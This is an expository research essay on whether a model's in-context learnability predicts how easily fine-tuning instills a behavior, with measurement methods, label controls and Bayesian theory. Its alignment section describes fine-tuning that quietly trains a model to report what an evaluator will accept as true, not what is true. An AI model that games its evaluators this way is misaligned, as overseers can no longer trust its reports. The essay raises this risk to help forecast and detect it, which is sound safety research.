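# In-context learnability as a predictor of how readily fine-tuning instills a behavior

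## What the prediction says and why it would be useful

Developers first train a large language model, a type of neural network, to predict the next word or piece of a word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. The model can then learn a new task in two ways. With in-context learning, someone puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern, with its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning instead trains the model further on such examples, which changes its weights. A natural conjecture is that the tasks a given model learns easily from a prompt are also the ones that fine-tuning instills quickly and correctly.

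In a simple case, a prompt lists "hot: cold", "early: late" and "full: empty", then ends with "tall:", and a model that has picked up the task of giving antonyms writes "short". Each worked pair is one shot, so this is a 3-shot prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically allowed 10 to 100 shots, as many as would fit in the model's input window. They write that fine-tuning typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) liken prompting with examples to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one, because only a prompted model has the examples in front of it when it answers.

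In both cases, the model has to infer the latent task, the unstated rule that links inputs to outputs, from the pairs. If we replace the antonyms with an arbitrary list, such as "hot: ladder", "early: copper", "full: Tuesday", nothing in the list determines what should follow "tall", for a person or a machine. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) use similar prompts, with shuffled outputs, as an uninformative baseline in their search for the function vector, an activation pattern that carries the demonstrated task.

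A model can score high on an arbitrary list of word pairs if the test repeats words from the list. It can find "hot" in the prompt and copy the paired word, "ladder", and enough passes of fine-tuning can store the same pair in the weights. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes copying a nearby example from integrating information across the prompt, and only the latter resembles learning a rule. So the tasks worth comparing are those where a rule determines the right answer for new inputs and models may differ in how familiar the rule is. Giving antonyms is one such task. Another is labeling cheerful messages "Horizontal" and gloomy ones "Vertical", which pairs a familiar distinction with unfamiliar labels.

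Antonyms are easy to learn from three examples, perhaps because ordinary text is full of opposites and the examples only have to point to a rule that the weights already encode. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns new tasks from scratch in the prompt or recognizes patterns from its training. If it mostly recognizes patterns, its success in the prompt partly reflects what it learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning starts from those same weights.

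### The prediction, stated exactly

Fix one pretrained model and collect many tasks. For each task, measure two quantities:

- In-context learnability is how much, and after how few shots, the model's performance on the task improves.
- Fine-tuning readiness is how few examples, or how small a change of the weights, fine-tuning needs to reach a set level on the task.

The prediction is that ranking tasks by how readily a model learns them in context will agree with ranking them by how readily fine-tuning instills them. Fine-tuning starts from the same weights for every task. This treats prompting and fine-tuning as two learning algorithms applied to one model, as Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) do in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*.

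A rank correlation puts a number on the agreement. For *n* tasks without ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of task *i*. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. If five tasks come out in the same order except that two neighbors have changed places, ρ is 0.9.

The prediction is about whether tasks rank in the same order under prompting and fine-tuning, not how well either method performs. Much of the literature examines which method works better, but that doesn't settle whether the rankings match. Fine-tuning could beat prompting by twenty points on every task while the rankings matched perfectly, or the two methods could have the same average accuracy but different accuracy on every task.

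The term "in-context learnability" has an earlier, more formal use. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, model pretraining text as a mixture of latent tasks and prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can learn such tasks in context from a modest number of examples. Their result gives guarantees for a class of tasks, whereas the prediction requires a measured score for one model on one task.

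### Three claims that are easy to run together

"In-context learnability predicts fine-tuning" can mean any of the following:

- (a) Tasks that are easy in the prompt are quick to fine-tune.
- (b) On tasks that are easy in the prompt, fine-tuning is also faithful: the trained model follows the intended rule on new kinds of input, and not merely a rule that fits the training examples.
- (c) Tasks that are hard in the prompt are hard to fine-tune.

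Neither claim (a) nor claim (c) implies the other, although they sound alike. Suppose every task that is easy to learn in context trains fast, but so do many tasks that the model can't learn in context, because changing the weights can create abilities that no prompt can elicit. Then (a) holds and (c) fails. A developer would learn something from a good in-context score but almost nothing from a bad one. The full rankings can agree closely only if both claims hold.

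Claim (b) is about which rule the model learns, which training speed cannot reveal. For example, the antonym pairs "happy: unhappy", "fair: unfair" and "kind: unkind" fit both the rule "give the opposite" and the rule "put 'un' in front". A model may reach a perfect score after fine-tuning on a few such pairs, and keep it on new words of the same sort, without revealing which rule it follows. Testing it on "hot" would distinguish the two, since the first rule gives "cold" and the second gives "unhot".

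A test of faithfulness therefore has to go beyond the training data. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) build such tests in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One of their training statements, about made-up creatures, is that "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the matching test reverses the comparison by asking whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. In a larger dataset, they also include rephrasings that keep the original direction, to check that the model has learned the material at all. A model that passed the rephrasings but failed the reversals would have quickly learned the wrong thing, or at least only part of the material.

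Faithfulness also depends on what the developer intended, which the examples may not show. Adding "un" is a valid rule, and it counts as unfaithful only because the developer wanted antonyms.

### Comparing tasks is different from comparing models

A related prediction, which is easier to test, is that on a single task, the models that do well from a prompt also fine-tune well. This could be true even if the prediction about tasks is false, as the invented figures below illustrate.

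| Task | Model A, 10-shot accuracy | Model A, examples to reach 90% | Model B, 10-shot accuracy | Model B, examples to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 80% | 400 | 90% | 300 |
| Past tense | 60% | 200 | 70% | 150 |
| Rhymes | 40% | 100 | 50% | 75 |

In every row, Model B does better at in-context learning and needs fewer training examples, so comparing the models on any of these tasks would suggest that in-context learning predicts fine-tuning. But within each model, the tasks that are easier to learn in context need more training examples. Antonyms are the easiest task in context and need the most training examples, and ρ across the tasks is −1 for both models.

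This can happen because models differ in general strength. A larger model with better pretraining may do better at nearly everything, whether it learns in context or through fine-tuning, and that alone makes the two methods' results agree across models. Holding the model fixed removes general strength from the comparison and leaves the differences in how well each task suits that model. A developer with one model and a list of possible training targets wants to know those differences.

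Comparing tasks also has a confound, because some tasks are easier for any learner. They might have two possible answers instead of thousands, shorter outputs, or cleaner data. The two methods could rank tasks the same way for that reason alone, which would tell us nothing about the particular model. A stricter test would compare both models and tasks. If Model A learns rhymes more easily than past tenses from examples in the prompt, and Model B does the reverse, then fine-tuning should show the same reversal. Neither a model's general strength nor a task's inherent difficulty could explain that result.

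"One model" here means one checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a particular point in training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) conjectures that the internal representations that support generalization from fine-tuning may suddenly break or recover during pretraining. If so, a ranking from one checkpoint might not hold for the next.

### Why alignment researchers want such a measure

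Alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Developers do much of this by fine-tuning on data that cover only a small fraction of the situations the system will meet. The LessWrong post *thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation*, which its author describes as tentative, gives the example of training a model to refuse to explain how to make napalm while staying otherwise useful. This objective is easy to state, but any dataset will miss many of the approaches a user could try. The post's broader point is that a small fine-tuning set cannot specify the target behavior by itself, so the result also depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

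Fine-tuning may substitute a different behavior for the intended one. Suppose a developer rewards honest answers, but the training examples fit "report what is true" and "report what the evaluator will accept as true" equally well. If the pretrained model has a ready internal representation of the second target but only a poor one of the first, fine-tuning may settle on the second, and the training scores would still look fine.

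*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) gives this worry some theoretical support in a very simple setting, a small linear network with more parameters than the data can determine. Among all the functions that fit the fine-tuning examples, training selects the one with the lowest total penalty, and the penalty on each input feature can depend on what pretraining learned about that feature. For some choices of initial weights it does not, so even in this network training may substitute familiar features but does not have to.

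Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a less formal account of the same kind for AI assistants. On their view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example strengthens whichever sort of character would have given that response. For example, insecure code fits a malicious programmer, but if the user asked for insecure code, it also fits an obedient one. The trait that training strengthens depends on which characters the model can already simulate and how well each fits the example.

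A developer could expose such a substitution before training, with little compute, by putting the intended training examples into the prompt, adding an input on which the candidate rules disagree, and looking at the answer. With the antonym pairs above, "unhot" would be a warning. Interest in this kind of forecast predates the popularity of prompting. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) suggests that analyzing a network before training can be a way to predict, with little compute, which features it might use. More recently, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) names predicting how broadly a fine-tuned behavior will spread as a goal for future work, so that developers can catch unintended effects before deployment.

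The measure would also help define the word "natural". Researchers often call a concept natural for a model without saying how to check. If the prediction held, a concept would be natural for a model to the extent that the model learns it from few in-context examples, and researchers could test what this definition implies about training.

The usefulness of the prediction depends on how far fine-tuning data can override the model's starting point. Lovering and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model depends both on how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on this account. If developers can always add enough decisive examples (such as "hot: cold" among the "un" words), a forecast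 from the prompt mainly saves them time. The forecast matters much more for targets such as honesty, where decisive examples are hard to write because the evaluator cannot always distinguish what is true from what only looks true.

### What would support or refute each claim

A clear positive rank correlation across many tasks within one model would support claim (a), provided it holds when the tasks share an answer format and both methods get the same examples. With only ten tasks, ρ has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A group of tasks that the model handles well after a few shots but that take unusually many examples to fine-tune would count against the claim. A single such task would refute only the stronger claim that easy tasks always train quickly.

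Testing claim (b) requires training data that fit more than one rule, and test inputs on which those rules give different answers. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) supplies a useful two-step design. The first step uses unambiguous data to check that the model represents both candidate features, and the second trains it on ambiguous data to see which feature it relies on. The claim is supported if fine-tuned models follow the intended rule more often on tasks with high in-context learnability. It fails if a model applies the intended rule when the examples are in the prompt but follows a different rule after training on the same examples. Accuracy on more examples of the training kind is irrelevant because all the candidate rules fit them.

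Claim (c) would be undermined by a set of tasks on which prompting stays near chance, however many examples the prompt holds, while fine-tuning succeeds with the same small number. The number has to match because, if fine-tuning gets ten thousand examples and the prompt has room for fifty, prompting may fail only because it has too few. Claim (c) matters most to anyone who wants reassurance from the test. A developer who finds that a model cannot pick up a harmful behavior from examples in its prompt may conclude that light fine-tuning would not instill it either, and that conclusion depends on claim (c).

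## How each kind of learnability is measured

Testing any of these claims requires two numbers for each task, one for in-context learnability and one for how readily fine-tuning instills the behavior. Researchers can measure each in several ways, and two reasonable measures of the same property can rank the same tasks in opposite orders.

### Scores for in-context learning

Most candidates start from the k-shot curve. Let *a*(*k*) be the model's accuracy on new inputs when the prompt holds *k* worked examples, so that *a*(0) is its zero-shot accuracy, with no examples at all. A single prompt gives a noisy value, because results vary with the choice of examples and even with their order, so experimenters average over many random prompts. If *K* is the largest number of shots they try, the curve yields these scores:

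- final accuracy: *a*(*K*)
- gain over zero-shot: *a*(*K*) − *a*(0)
- shots to threshold: the smallest *k* at which *a*(*k*) reaches a chosen level, such as 50%

Measures of in-context learnability can disagree. In an invented example, a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on Task A and from 5% to 70% on Task B between 0 and 16 shots. Task B has the larger gain even though its final accuracy is lower.

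| Measure | Task A | Task B | Easier task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 16 shots | 80% | 70% | A |
| Gain over zero-shot | 20 points | 65 points | B |
| Share of zero-shot errors removed | 50% | 68% | B |
| Shots to reach 50% | 0 | 6 | A |

Ranking the tasks by gain and ranking them by final accuracy are both defensible. Task A might be a yes-or-no question, where guessing gets about 50%, while Task B might require an answer format that nobody could guess. Much of B's gain would then come from picking up the format, which takes only an example or two. Gain also leaves out A's higher starting accuracy, which matters to a developer forecasting how many training examples a model needs to reach 90%. Final accuracy doesn't show how much the model learned from the examples, so a model that scored 80% with no examples and learned nothing from sixteen would look as good as the model in the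 table.

The choice of threshold also affects the result. At 50%, Task A passes before the model has seen any examples, and at 75%, Task B never passes. Wies and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold in their formal definition of in-context learnability. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, some number of examples must bring the model's error within ε of the lowest error any predictor could achieve, with probability at least 1 − δ. A task with noisy labels, where even a perfect predictor would reach only 75%, can therefore count as learnable just as a clean one can. Outside synthetic tasks, though, experimenters rarely know the lowest achievable error.

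Accuracy counts only whether the model's top answer is right. Code length uses the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The experimenter scores each answer before the model sees it as an example, then adds up the results:

*L* = Σᵢ −log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, examples 1 to *i* − 1).

An answer with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to encode, and an answer with a probability of one sixteenth takes 4 bits. Suppose that on four successive examples of Task A, the model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Encoding them takes 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 bits, or 2.8 bits in total. On Task B, the probabilities are 0.03, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 5.1, 2.3, 1.0 and 0.5 bits, or 8.9 in total. Task A is therefore more learnable in context as measured by code length, and more than half of Task B's total comes from the first answer, before the model had seen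 any examples.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) splits such a total into the bits the final predictor would need to encode every answer and the excess bits used before the predictor got that good. If we use the bits for the last answer to estimate the final predictor's bits per answer, the excess is 1.5 bits for Task A and 6.8 for Task B. On a graph of bits per answer against examples seen, the excess is the area between the curve and its final level, so it measures how much the model still had to learn.

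Chlon and Huang (2026) prove in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that when the order of the examples carries no information, the expected total equals the sum of the held-out learning curve. The total can therefore summarize the whole curve in one number. When they checked this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the individual terms came within two standard errors of the held-out curves. They also note that learning curves can cross, so a curve with a lower total isn't necessarily lower at 16 shots.

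Code length can separate tasks after their accuracies have leveled off. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tracked Falcon models on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences to label as positive or negative. Accuracy leveled off quickly, but the predicted probabilities kept improving as the prompt grew. Measuring the full curve also takes little compute, because a language model predicts every token in its input from the tokens before it. One pass over a prompt with fifty examples therefore gives its prediction at every shot count up to fifty. But long answers take more bits than short ones, so comparing tasks requires an adjustment, such as dividing each total by the code length of the same answers with no examples.

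### Recognizing a known task or learning a new one

Two tasks can have identical k-shot curves for different reasons. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a task it already learned in pretraining, then applies that knowledge. In task learning, the model picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that it did not see in pretraining. The antonym prompt mostly calls for recognition, while labeling cheerful messages "Horizontal" requires some learning.

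The difference matters for the prediction because recognition may say little about how a model takes up something new. Three changes to the labels help separate the two. With movie reviews, they work as follows:

- Shuffled labels: each review gets "positive" or "negative" at random. The prompt still shows the topic, the format and the possible answers, so any remaining benefit comes from recognition.
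- Flipped labels: every good review gets "negative" and every bad one "positive". A model that only recognizes the task gives the usual answers and scores below chance.
- Meaningless labels: "A" and "B" replace the familiar words. The model can still tell good reviews from bad ones, but only the examples reveal which label goes with which.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues shuffled the labels and, as Kossen and colleagues report, found that performance dropped only marginally. They concluded that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt. Pan and colleagues then compared GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models and found that task recognition alone gave respectable scores but did not improve with larger models or more examples. Task learning, however, appeared as models grew and kept improving with more examples.

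Kossen and colleagues repeated the shuffled-label test on nine classification tasks with models from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, using every prompt length from zero examples to the most that would fit. Shuffling the labels worsened the predictions of the largest model, Llama 2 70B, on every task. The average log-likelihood of its label predictions fell by 0.51 on SST-2 and by 0.80 on AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic, but by only 0.04 on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. If the logarithms are natural, a drop of 0.51 means the typical probability fell by about 40%. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed most of the effect because they always used 16 examples, measured only accuracy, and tested just one model with more than 20 billion parameters.

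Shuffled labels can still help a model, and Chlon and Huang's analysis explains why. They define the gain from a set of examples as the bits saved on a new answer compared with having no examples, and prove that on average

gain = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, for instance by showing that every answer is one of two words. Decoding loss is the performance lost when the model uses the stored information imperfectly. Examples with shuffled labels store no information about the answer, so they can contribute at most prior repair. The gain from correct examples minus the gain from shuffled ones would therefore roughly measure what the model learned from the labels. False labels can also mislead a model, which would make the difference too large.

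Flipped labels test how far examples in the prompt can override a model's prior knowledge. According to Kossen and colleagues, Wei and colleagues claimed in 2023 that large models can override their prior knowledge, whereas small ones do not change their predictions. Kossen and colleagues dispute both claims. In their tests, even the smaller models moved toward the flipped labels, and accuracy often rose well above chance. However, predictions stayed less certain than with normal labels, and the gap stopped shrinking as examples filled the prompt. The models learned meaningless labels more slowly than normal labels but faster than flipped ones. This ordering would be expected if the speed of in-context learning depends on the model's prior, the weight it gives a task before seeing any examples.

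*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting with fine-tuning in a more recent flipped-label test. It uses Google's Gemma-2 27B on Navigate, a task that asks whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, prompting did badly and fine-tuning did much better, though all the methods began below chance on the altered tasks. The model's prior slowed both kinds of learning at first, but fine-tuning was better at overcoming it. In-context results could therefore correctly predict which version of a task is harder to learn by fine-tuning, but be far off on how much harder it is.

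Models can also learn some new information from examples in the prompt. Kossen and colleagues built a dataset from private messages between two of them and asked models to identify who wrote each one. No model could have seen the messages in pretraining, but nearly all of them did better than chance using only the examples in the prompt. The models may already have had a general notion of writing style, in which case they only had to learn how these two people write.

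Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, show how much such existing knowledge contributes. They altered text-classification tasks in two ways. One version replaced the answers with arbitrary tokens, and the other kept the answers but consistently replaced the tokens of the input text, so that the reviews became gibberish with the same underlying pattern. A learner with no prior knowledge should be able to learn both versions. Llama 2 70B averaged above 80% with altered answers but stayed near or below chance with altered inputs, however many examples the prompt held. (The scores are macro F1, which averages performance over the classes.) A simple word-count classifier trained on the same altered inputs reached about 50%, against 41% for guessing, so the inputs still contained a learnable pattern, though a weak one.

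They propose that the model combines tasks it already knows, judging the review as usual and then translating the verdict into the new token. To test this, they drew 500 random translations, such as "positive" to one arbitrary token and "negative" to another, and measured how well the model learned each one alone and as part of the full task. The rank correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across datasets, which moderately supports the explanation. The results also show that in-context learnability can differ between tasks of the same form, even within one model.

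Familiar translations were easier than random ones. On DBpedia, the dataset with the most categories, Llama 2 70B scored 59.8% on random translations, 84.5% on antonyms, 93.3% on related keywords and 95.8% on synonyms, each with 32 examples. The prompt always contained the pair the model needed, so it could have scored perfectly by copying, but even copying was evidently harder when the pairs made no sense.

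Recognition and learning are not sharply distinct, and a score for either depends on the checkpoint. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context performance. Two checkpoints could therefore have similar k-shot scores but rely on recognition to different degrees, so a developer has reason to run the label controls on the exact checkpoint they plan to fine-tune.

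### Scores for fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the closest measure to "shots to threshold" is the smallest number of training examples the model needs to reach a set level of performance. Bornschein and colleagues tested Gemma-2 27B on Parity-20, where the model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and must answer "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. It reached 100% accuracy after fine-tuning on about 100 examples, but struggled to reach 2% with 300 examples in the prompt.

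This looks like the kind of task that would undermine claim (c), since the model fails to learn it in context but learns it easily from fewer examples through fine-tuning. But it is only one task, and the scoring is strict because all 20 digits must be right. A model that got each digit right 80% of the time, independently, would get the whole string right only about 1% of the time. Scoring each digit separately would show whether the model learned nothing from the prompt or almost enough to pass.

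Fine-tuning learnability can be measured in training examples or in training steps. The two counts differ when examples are repeated. For example, 15 passes over 100 examples, with one example per step, take 1,500 steps. A task might need few examples but many passes, so it would rank as easy by the first measure and hard by the second. The prediction mostly concerns the number of examples, but a developer who wants to know how early in training a behavior will appear needs the number of steps.

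Code length can also measure learnability under fine-tuning. The experimenter has the model predict the next answer, records the code length of the correct answer, and trains on that example before moving to the next. The formula is the same as for prompting, except that earlier examples affect the prediction through the weights. Bornschein and colleagues use this procedure to choose training settings, because it tests the model on every example before training on it. Using the same examples in the same order for prompting and fine-tuning would give two matched learning curves per task.

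Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, build a measure on this total. They subtract what the fully trained model would pay for the same number of new examples:

excess description length = *L* − *n* × (average loss on new data after training).

The result estimates how much generalizable information the training data put into the weights. If the labels are random, the model may memorize them, but its loss on new data does not improve, so the expected excess is zero.

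Excess is low both when a task has nothing to learn and when the model had mastered the task before training. A ranking by excess alone would therefore put random labels next to the easiest tasks. Gain over zero-shot is also near zero in both cases. Reporting the final loss alongside either measure distinguishes the two.

Donoway and colleagues use their measure to distinguish eliciting a capability the model already has from teaching it a new one. This distinction closely parallels the one between recognition and learning in the prompt. In their toy models, eliciting can be very fast. If the model already has a few candidate rules, a single example that fits only one of them can be enough to identify the right one. Teaching may require the model to see many separate pieces. With 20 equally common pieces, it takes about 72 random examples on average to see each at least once, and the information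 absorbed per example can rise before it falls. These are idealized calculations, not measurements on language models, but they suggest that the shape of a training curve contains information that a single threshold leaves out.

Learning the answer format can distort that shape, because it often produces a quick early improvement that has little to do with the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A result from Bornschein and colleagues may show this problem. On Hyperbaton, which asks which of two sentences orders its adjectives correctly, Gemma-2 2B averaged 1.4% accuracy over the course of ordinary fine-tuning. Random choice would give 50%, so the model probably wasn't producing valid options. When the training prompts also included worked examples, the average was 85.2%.

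Readiness can also mean how little the weights have to change. Write θ₀ for the pretrained weights, Δ for the change and *r* for a limit on its size. The score is then the lowest loss within reach:

*R*(*r*) = min loss(θ₀ + Δ), over all Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ *r*.

A task with a low *R* at small *r* lies close to what the model already does. It isn't possible to search every change to the weights, but recording loss and distance throughout a training run gives an upper bound on *R*. Distance is an imperfect measure because the same distance can matter far more in one layer than in another. LoRA restricts the search further by training only a small low-rank addition to the weights, so its distances should not be mixed with those from full fine-tuning.

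A related score measures how stable the trained model's performance is when its weights change. After training, the experimenter adds small random noise to the weights and measures the average rise in loss. A small rise means that the weights lie in a broad region where many nearby settings also perform the task. It seems plausible that training reaches broad regions more easily than narrow ones, and that later training is less likely to erase what the model learned there. Whether tasks that are easy to learn in context lead to broader regions has to be tested separately.

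Measuring whether fine-tuning is faithful requires a separate score, the share of answers that follow the intended rule on inputs where competing rules would give a different answer. It helps to report the share that follows each competing rule too. If 40% of answers follow the intended rule, the other 60% could all follow one competing rule or could be nonsense, and a developer would respond differently to each.

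The intended rule must also still determine the answer for the new inputs. Ghosh and colleagues trained models on one artificial language and tested them on five others that differed from it in progressively more grammar rules. With both prompting and fine-tuning, what the models learned carried over well only to the most similar language. This test is useful for measuring how far learning spreads, but a model can fail on a language with different rules while still following the original ones.

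### The ceiling problem

Final accuracy after fine-tuning is the easiest score to find in published results, but it is often useless for testing the prediction. If every task ends near 100%, the scores vary too little to show a meaningful correlation with in-context learnability. Suppose five tasks end between 98.8% and 99.4%, each measured on 1,000 test inputs. The standard error of each score is about 0.3 points, so a rerun could easily change their order. If all five scores are equal, the rank correlation is undefined.

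Ghosh and colleagues scored 18 models by how reliably each one prefers valid strings to near misses, with 1 as a perfect score and 0.5 as chance. After enough fine-tuning, for example on 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. In context, with at most 32 strings, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Because the final fine-tuning scores barely differ, correlating them with the in-context scores would show almost nothing, whatever the true relationship. These figures compare models on one language, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing tasks within one model. Averaged over training sets of 1 to 1,024 strings, the families' fine-tuning scores varied slightly more, from 0.88 to 0.93.

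A ceiling effect also weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments. They compared how well Llama 2 70B learned random translations in context with how well a linear regression learned them, and took the lack of correlation as evidence against the model running such a regression internally. But the regression scored 100% on nearly every translation. Its scores did not vary on two of the three sets of labels, and on DBpedia, where the rank correlation was 0.01, it averaged 99.9%. The performance gap between the two learners is evidence that they differ, but the lack of correlation adds little.

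Measuring earlier breaks many of the ties between tasks that end at 100%. One may need 20 examples to reach 90% and another 2,000, a difference large enough to rank them reliably. Using harder tasks also helps. Bornschein and colleagues used 23 Big-Bench Hard tasks, which were chosen because they were difficult for models in 2022, and Gemma-2 27B's results on them still varied widely. With ordinary fine-tuning on up to 150 examples per task, its average accuracy over the course of training ranged from 4.0% on multi-step arithmetic to 99.7% on using an account of someone's day to work out when they could have gone somewhere. However, tasks that never reach the accuracy threshold can only be scored as "more than 150 examples", so they tie for last place.

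### Training settings and matched data

A fine-tuning score depends on the training recipe as well as the task. Donoway and colleagues note that a high learning rate may lower the final loss but worsen early predictions, which raises the code length. The ranking of two tasks could reverse because the recipe suits one better than the other.

Bornschein and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning settings by trying three learning rates and between 1 and 15 passes over the data. For Gemma-2 9B with 150 examples, average accuracy on Big-Bench Hard was 69.7% with the best settings for each task and 60.2% with the best single recipe for all tasks. That single recipe used 15 passes, the most they tried, so more passes might have helped. LoRA beat full fine-tuning by 6 points with 30 examples but by only half a point with 150. The choice of method could therefore change how many examples are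 needed to reach a threshold, while hardly affecting the final score.

One option is to rank the tasks by fine-tuning learnability twice, once with a fixed recipe and once with settings tuned for each task. If the two rankings differ a lot, their correlations with in-context learnability may also differ, and any single value of ρ would be weak evidence.

The data need to match as well, so a 32-shot test should be compared with a fine-tuning score at 32 examples. Ghosh and colleagues gave both methods the same strings, then compared fine-tuning results at the best of 50 training passes with in-context results at the best number of repetitions. The median best number of passes was 7.5 for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3, so stopping all training after five passes would have favored some models over others. Repeating examples in the prompt made results worse because it used up space.

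Even with matched data, noise in the scores pulls a correlation toward zero. If repeated measurements of the same tasks correlate at *r*₁ for in-context learnability and *r*₂ for fine-tuning readiness, the observed correlation is roughly the true correlation times √(*r*₁*r*₂). If *r*₁ is 0.6 and *r*₂ is 0.5, a perfect correlation would show up as about 0.55. Telling a weak relationship from a noisily measured one requires rerunning both measurements with new examples and random seeds.

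A shared starting point can push the correlation up instead. Prompting and fine-tuning both begin with the model's zero-shot ability, so tasks on which the model already does well will tend to score high on both sides, even if learning from the prompt has nothing to do with learning in training. Using gains does not fix this, because subtracting the same zero-shot score from both sides also makes them move together. A partial correlation removes the part that zero-shot accuracy explains:

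ρ(xy·z) = (ρ(xy) − ρ(xz)ρ(yz)) / √((1 − ρ(xz)²)(1 − ρ(yz)²)),

where *x* is in-context learnability, *y* is fine-tuning readiness and *z* is zero-shot accuracy. If *x* and *y* correlate at 0.6 and each correlates with *z* at 0.7, the partial correlation is only about 0.22. In that case, asking the model to do the task without any examples would forecast fine-tuning better than the k-shot test does.

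## Why the two kinds of learning might find the same tasks easy

The two scores might agree because both reflect the model's zero-shot ability, but then the k-shot test would add nothing to a zero-shot test. A better explanation would be that prompting and fine-tuning work in similar ways inside the model, so the same things make a task easy for both. Two proposed theories of in-context learning could support this explanation. In the Bayesian theory, the examples help the model choose among tasks it already knows. In the gradient descent theory, the model runs something like a training process on the examples as it reads them.

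### Choosing among tasks the model already knows

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) traces in-context learning to the structure of ordinary documents. A Wikipedia biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can better predict the next word if it has inferred that it is reading a biography. Pretraining on such documents therefore rewards a model for inferring what kind of text it is reading. When a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", the same skill lets the model infer that a nationality comes next.

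*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the formula for a discrete set of latent tasks. For a new input *x* and examples *D*, the probability of an answer *y* is

p(y | x, D) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) p(z | D).

In this theory, each latent task *z* has its own prediction, and the model averages these predictions, weighting each by the task's probability given the examples. Starting from the prior *p*(*z*), the examples shift weight between tasks but don't change what each task predicts.

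Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset. Each pretraining document followed one of five concepts, each a hidden Markov model, which is a set of probabilities for moving between hidden states that produce tokens. Small transformers learned these documents and then received prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but it stayed flat when all the pretraining documents followed a single concept. In-context learning also failed when the documents were random sequences containing every possible pair of neighboring tokens. The models apparently needed practice at telling concepts apart, not just exposure to the tokens. Five concepts is a tiny number, though, and nobody can list the latent tasks of a large language model, so researchers have to infer its prior over them.

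### How the prior sets the number of shots

The formula gives an estimate of how many shots a task needs. Take a target task with prior π and treat all the other tasks as a single rival. Let *d* be the evidence per example, which is the average number of bits by which the target predicts an example better than the rival does. If the examples are independent, the log-odds after *n* of them are about

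log₂(π / (1 − π)) + *nd*.

The target has half the total weight when this reaches zero. For a small prior, that happens at

*n* ≈ log₂(1/π) / *d*.

Suppose each example is four times as probable under the target as under the rival, which is 2 bits of evidence. A task with a prior of 2⁻⁴, or one in sixteen, needs about 2 examples. A task with a prior of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, needs about 10. The second prior is 65,536 times smaller, but overcoming it takes only about eight more examples.

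The learning curve for the rarer task is also steep. The target's weight is about 6% after 8 shots, 50% after 10 and 94% after 12, so an experimenter who stopped at 8 would record almost no learning. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model commits to the single most probable concept instead of averaging over concepts, which would make the change even more abrupt. Averaging scores over many prompts could smooth out such jumps.

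Wies and colleagues prove a version of the result that bounds how many examples a model needs, whereas Xie and colleagues' guarantee applies as the number of examples goes to infinity. The bound is polynomial in the logarithm of one over the smallest prior and in one over the evidence per example. It still holds when labels are randomly flipped, because the inputs also carry evidence about the task. This fits the finding that models can recognize a task from examples with wrong labels.

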